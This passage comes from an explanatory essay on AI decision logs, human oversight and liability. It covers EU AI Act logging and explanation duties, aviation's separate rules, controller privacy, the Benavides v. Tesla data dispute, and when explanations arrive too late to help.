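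A log of what the system displayed can protect the operator. At Three Mile Island, it would have recorded that the indicator light was off while the valve was open. In the controller's case, it would prove that the message didn't show how old the altitude reading was. This protection depends on the reviewers, who should look at what was on the screen before they read the rest of the log. The operator also needs access to the same record as the accuser.

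The protection is uneven, though. If the controller follows bad advice, the log contains the message that misled them. If they override good advice and the aircraft collide, it contains the correct instruction they rejected. If they override bad advice, the flights pass safely and probably nobody reads the log. This gives a controller who worries about a future trial a reason to follow the aid when in doubt, which works against calibrated reliance. An air traffic service could reduce this pressure by reviewing good overrides too, and by promising not to punish reasonable ones.

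### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets out who must record and keep logs and who must explain decisions, but not who pays compensation. It puts duties on the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The duties below apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and the triage of emergency calls, and safety components of products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

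The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU AI Act to postpone many of these duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the amending regulation took effect on 27 July and left the Act's general starting date unchanged.

| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
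| 12, logging | The provider builds the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life | 2 December 2027 for Annex III; 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
| 14, human oversight | The provider designs it so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it | Same |
| 19, provider's logs | The provider keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | Same |
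| 26, deployer's duties | The deployer keeps the logs it controls for at least six months and assigns oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority | Same |
| 73, serious incidents | The provider reports to the authorities within 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 after serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 |
| 86, right to an explanation | The deployer explains the AI's role and the main elements of a decision to the person affected | 2 August 2026 |

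Articles 73 and 86 were not postponed, but they may have little effect yet because both depend on a system being high-risk, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The Omnibus also exempts systems already on the market by the relevant date unless their design changes significantly. A hospital aid first sold in July 2028 could stay on sale unchanged without an Article 12 log, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

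Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Its stated purposes don't include explaining a single decision, so a log could comply and still leave out the inputs an analyst needs to replay the decision.

It is also unclear whether a ten-word message would satisfy Article 14. The Act requires oversight that is "appropriate and proportionate", so training could supply most of the explanation. But Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly and remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. If an operator had too little time or training to do either, a court might examine the provider's design or the deployer's staffing before the operator's conduct.

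*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act's definition of a serious incident is based mainly on harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses. Under that definition, nobody would have to report a missed conflict in which two aircraft happened to pass safely. Article 73 does protect later investigations, because until the provider has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect the search for causes.

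The right to an explanation covers only Annex III systems and decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 86 AI Act Right to explanation of individual decision-making*. It excludes the safety components listed in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, including those for managing road traffic and supplying electricity. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, adds that the right applies only where data protection law doesn't already provide one. Someone whose emergency call received a low priority might be able to use Article 86, but a passenger on Flight A could not, because Annex III doesn't include air traffic control.

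### Why aviation follows a separate route

Aviation has its own safety law, so the AI Act applies to it indirectly. Article 108 requires the European Commission to take Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act into account when it makes aviation rules for AI safety components. The Omnibus extended this requirement to more parts of aviation law.

EASA wrote its proposed specifications, NPA 2025-07, in response to that section. They are meant first for the aviation domains named in Article 108, and perhaps later for others. EASA still described them as a proposal in its September 2026 conference paper, so they don't yet bind anyone.

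Section 2 includes logging and human oversight, but not retention, incident reports or the right to an explanation. For machinery, however, the Omnibus requires the Commission to carry over the duties on retention and incident reporting as well, by August 2028. Aviation needs the reporting duty less, because a 2014 EU regulation already requires staff to report many safety events within 72 hours, including some that harmed nobody. But the Omnibus does not add the six-month minimum for keeping AI logs to aviation law.

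The rules also have not settled who is responsible. EASA's paper suggests that authorities ask applicants who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation. It also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

### Safety investigators and courts

The sole purpose of an accident investigation under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation is to prevent future accidents, whereas courts have to apportion blame or liability.

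An investigator and a court can therefore draw different conclusions from the same log. The investigator may need only to find that the aid treated an old altitude as current and to recommend a correction. A court hearing a claim for damages would have to decide whether the developer should have tested for this, whether the air traffic service should have noticed it, and whether the controller should have checked the radar label.

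Annex 13 restricts the use of cockpit voice recordings and air traffic control recordings outside the investigation. The authorities can release them after weighing the benefit against the likely harm to future investigations. Annex 13 doesn't mention logs from AI aids, so a court might treat them as ordinary business records.

Controllers have reason to care about the difference. In 2001, a trainee controller in Japan gave an instruction to the wrong flight, and two Japanese airliners nearly collided. About 100 people were injured in the evasive manoeuvre. Japan's Supreme Court upheld the criminal convictions of the trainee and the supervisor in 2010.

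The usual compromise is a "just culture", in which organisations don't punish people for mistakes that are reasonable given their training and experience, but still act on gross negligence and deliberate violations. EU aviation law gives this protection to staff who report events, though it does not override national criminal law.

Denmark's experience suggests that such protection encourages reporting. After a 2001 law introduced confidential, non-punitive reporting, reports to the country's air traffic service rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The law also made reporting compulsory and covered more kinds of event, so protection from punishment can't explain the whole increase.

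Automatic logging doesn't remove the need for people to report incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A controller who distrusts the log can stop pressing the button that marks an odd instruction, and staff can oppose new recorders. American pilots' unions have long resisted cockpit cameras, despite repeated recommendations from the NTSB.

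### Privacy and surveillance at work

A log used to evaluate the aid can also be used to evaluate the controller, because it contains their voice, their response times and every instruction they overrode. EU data protection law still applies to this data, so an employer needs a defined purpose for collecting it and can't keep it longer than that purpose requires.

The AI Act sets a minimum of six months for keeping logs, though other laws can change it. A service also has to coordinate the retention periods of its different recorders. International rules require air traffic services to keep radio and radar recordings for at least 30 days. If a service kept the aid's log for six months but deleted the radio recordings after 30 days, an analyst examining a four-month-old case would know what the aid had displayed but not what the controller had said over the radio.

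Deleting names doesn't make a log anonymous, because the duty roster shows who was working at each position and when. Airlines handle this better in their flight data monitoring programmes. EU rules require these programmes to be non-punitive and to protect the source of the data, and many airlines let only a trusted "gatekeeper" link a flight to its crew.

The same approach would suit AI logs. Managers need to know whether response times are falling across a centre, but they don't need a ranking of individual controllers. If an employer used another AI system to produce such a ranking, that system could itself be high-risk, because Annex III includes AI for monitoring and evaluating workers.

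Fernando and colleagues propose adapting explanations to an operator's brain and heart signals. Since February 2025, however, the AI Act has banned AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. A display that simplifies itself when a controller is overloaded might fall under the safety exception, but using the same signals in a performance review would not.

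### *Benavides v. Tesla*

Retention rules don't help much if one side in a dispute has the only complete copy of the data. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

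In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports $42.6 million in total compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber supports Tesla and argues that the verdict would force manufacturers to adopt non-standard safety features.

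The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or losing data and video from the seconds before the crash. A forensic expert they hired found evidence on the car's computer that Tesla had the data. Tesla said it had made a mistake and honestly hadn't thought the data was there. The jury decided whether the car was defective and whether Tesla had given adequate warnings, so its verdict doesn't settle which account is right.

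Either account is a reason not to leave the manufacturer as the log's only holder, since an honest mistake can hide a log as effectively as deliberate concealment. The plaintiffs' federal case dates from 2021, two years after the crash, so a log deleted after six months would have been gone by then. A serious event should therefore automatically suspend the log's scheduled deletion.

The air traffic service should hold the full log for the controller's aid, and the developer should get a copy for fixing faults. An independent body can hold digital fingerprints of the log, which would reveal any later changes. Private drivers can't run a data centre, but their cars could keep a local copy of the log after a crash and give the owner a receipt listing everything the car uploaded. With such a receipt, the Benavides family's lawyers would have known what to ask for.

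A deployer also needs rights against its suppliers. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company that builds a product on another company's model can be legally responsible for the product but lack the technical information to prove that it complies. The Omnibus requires the two companies to agree in writing on information and technical access, and adds fines for failing to do so. Outside investigators are worse off. Dehghantanha and Homayoun find no standard procedure for getting evidence from a provider.

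European courts will soon have a stronger way to obtain logs. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has presented a plausible case. If the manufacturer doesn't disclose it, for example because it failed to keep a log it should have kept, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

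Whoever holds the log need not be allowed to read all of it. The following division would suit an air traffic service, though no law requires it.

| Reader | Access |
|---|---|
| Controller involved | Everything about the event, after giving a first account from memory |
| Safety analyst or trainer | The event without names |
| Line manager | Figures for the whole group |
| Developer | Inputs, outputs and software version; voice recordings only if needed to find the fault |
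| Accident investigator | Everything |
| Court | The parts relevant to the case, after considering the effect on future safety reporting |
| Injured person or bereaved family | A plain account of the findings, and the evidence itself through the court |

### When an explanation comes too late

None of these safeguards can undo the harm. *Explainability and the Fourth AI Revolution* (Michael, 2021) gives the example of a medical system that prescribes strong antidepressants to a patient with flu symptoms because the patient didn't smile during the examination. If the reason comes out only after the drugs have caused suicidal thoughts, nobody will have had a chance to intervene.

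Michael also argues that people judge a decision less critically once it has taken effect. In his example, software crops a black girl out of a school photograph and later gives the explanation that the picture was for the yearbook of a boys-only school. A reviewer might accept this too readily, because rejecting it would mean admitting that a biased decision went ahead.

He would prefer the machine to propose decisions with reasons and a human to vet them before anyone acts, though he concedes that this isn't always possible. It clearly is possible for the antidepressants, because the patient can wait while a doctor reads the reason, so the objection to deferral is decisive there. It is equally decisive for refusing a benefit, rejecting a job applicant or keeping someone in detention. These decisions may be urgent for an organisation with a backlog, but the urgency comes from a staffing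 problem rather than a short decision window.

In an imminent mid-air collision, by contrast, passengers couldn't contest a climb command in five seconds even with a perfect explanation, and doing nothing could also kill them. Here the objection is about whether a machine should have this authority at all. Similar reasoning might justify an automatic defence against incoming missiles, but not a weapon that selects a person as its target, because that person can never contest the decision and holding fire is often possible.

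Emergency dispatch is a harder case because minutes matter, but the caller is still on the line and can object. Suppose an AI tool sorts 1,000 calls a day and gives 300 a low priority, 20 of them wrongly. If the call handler needs 10 seconds to read a short reason, reading one for every call would take about 2.8 hours of staff time a day, while reading them only for the low-priority calls would take 50 minutes. If the handler then caught 8 of the 20 errors, 8 people would get help sooner. The handler could also tell callers why they have to wait and which symptoms should make them call back. Explanations given before a decision takes effect are most valuable when the decision withholds something from a person who can still respond.

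People can contest the limits on a machine's authority in advance, even when there is no time to contest what it does. TCAS, for example, commands only climbs, descents and limits on vertical speed, and only when a collision threatens. A dispatch aid could raise a call's priority by itself but need a human to lower it. A bank's fraud system could hold a payment for an hour but not close the account. Regulators, staff and the public can debate such rules for months, with as much explanation as they want.

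Advance limits reduce the harm a wrong decision can do, but they don't prevent every error. The left turn would have satisfied any sensible limit on the controller's aid, even though the altitude was six seconds old. The people at risk rarely help set the limits, so passengers depend on a regulator to set them well.

No-fault compensation can cover some of the remaining harm. Under the Montreal Convention, which covers most international flights, an airline is liable for a passenger's death or injury in an accident regardless of fault, up to 151,880 special drawing rights, or roughly $200,000. An injured passenger can claim up to that amount before anyone interprets the log. Above that amount, the airline can avoid paying by proving that it wasn't negligent or that somebody else was solely to blame, and the log becomes evidence again.
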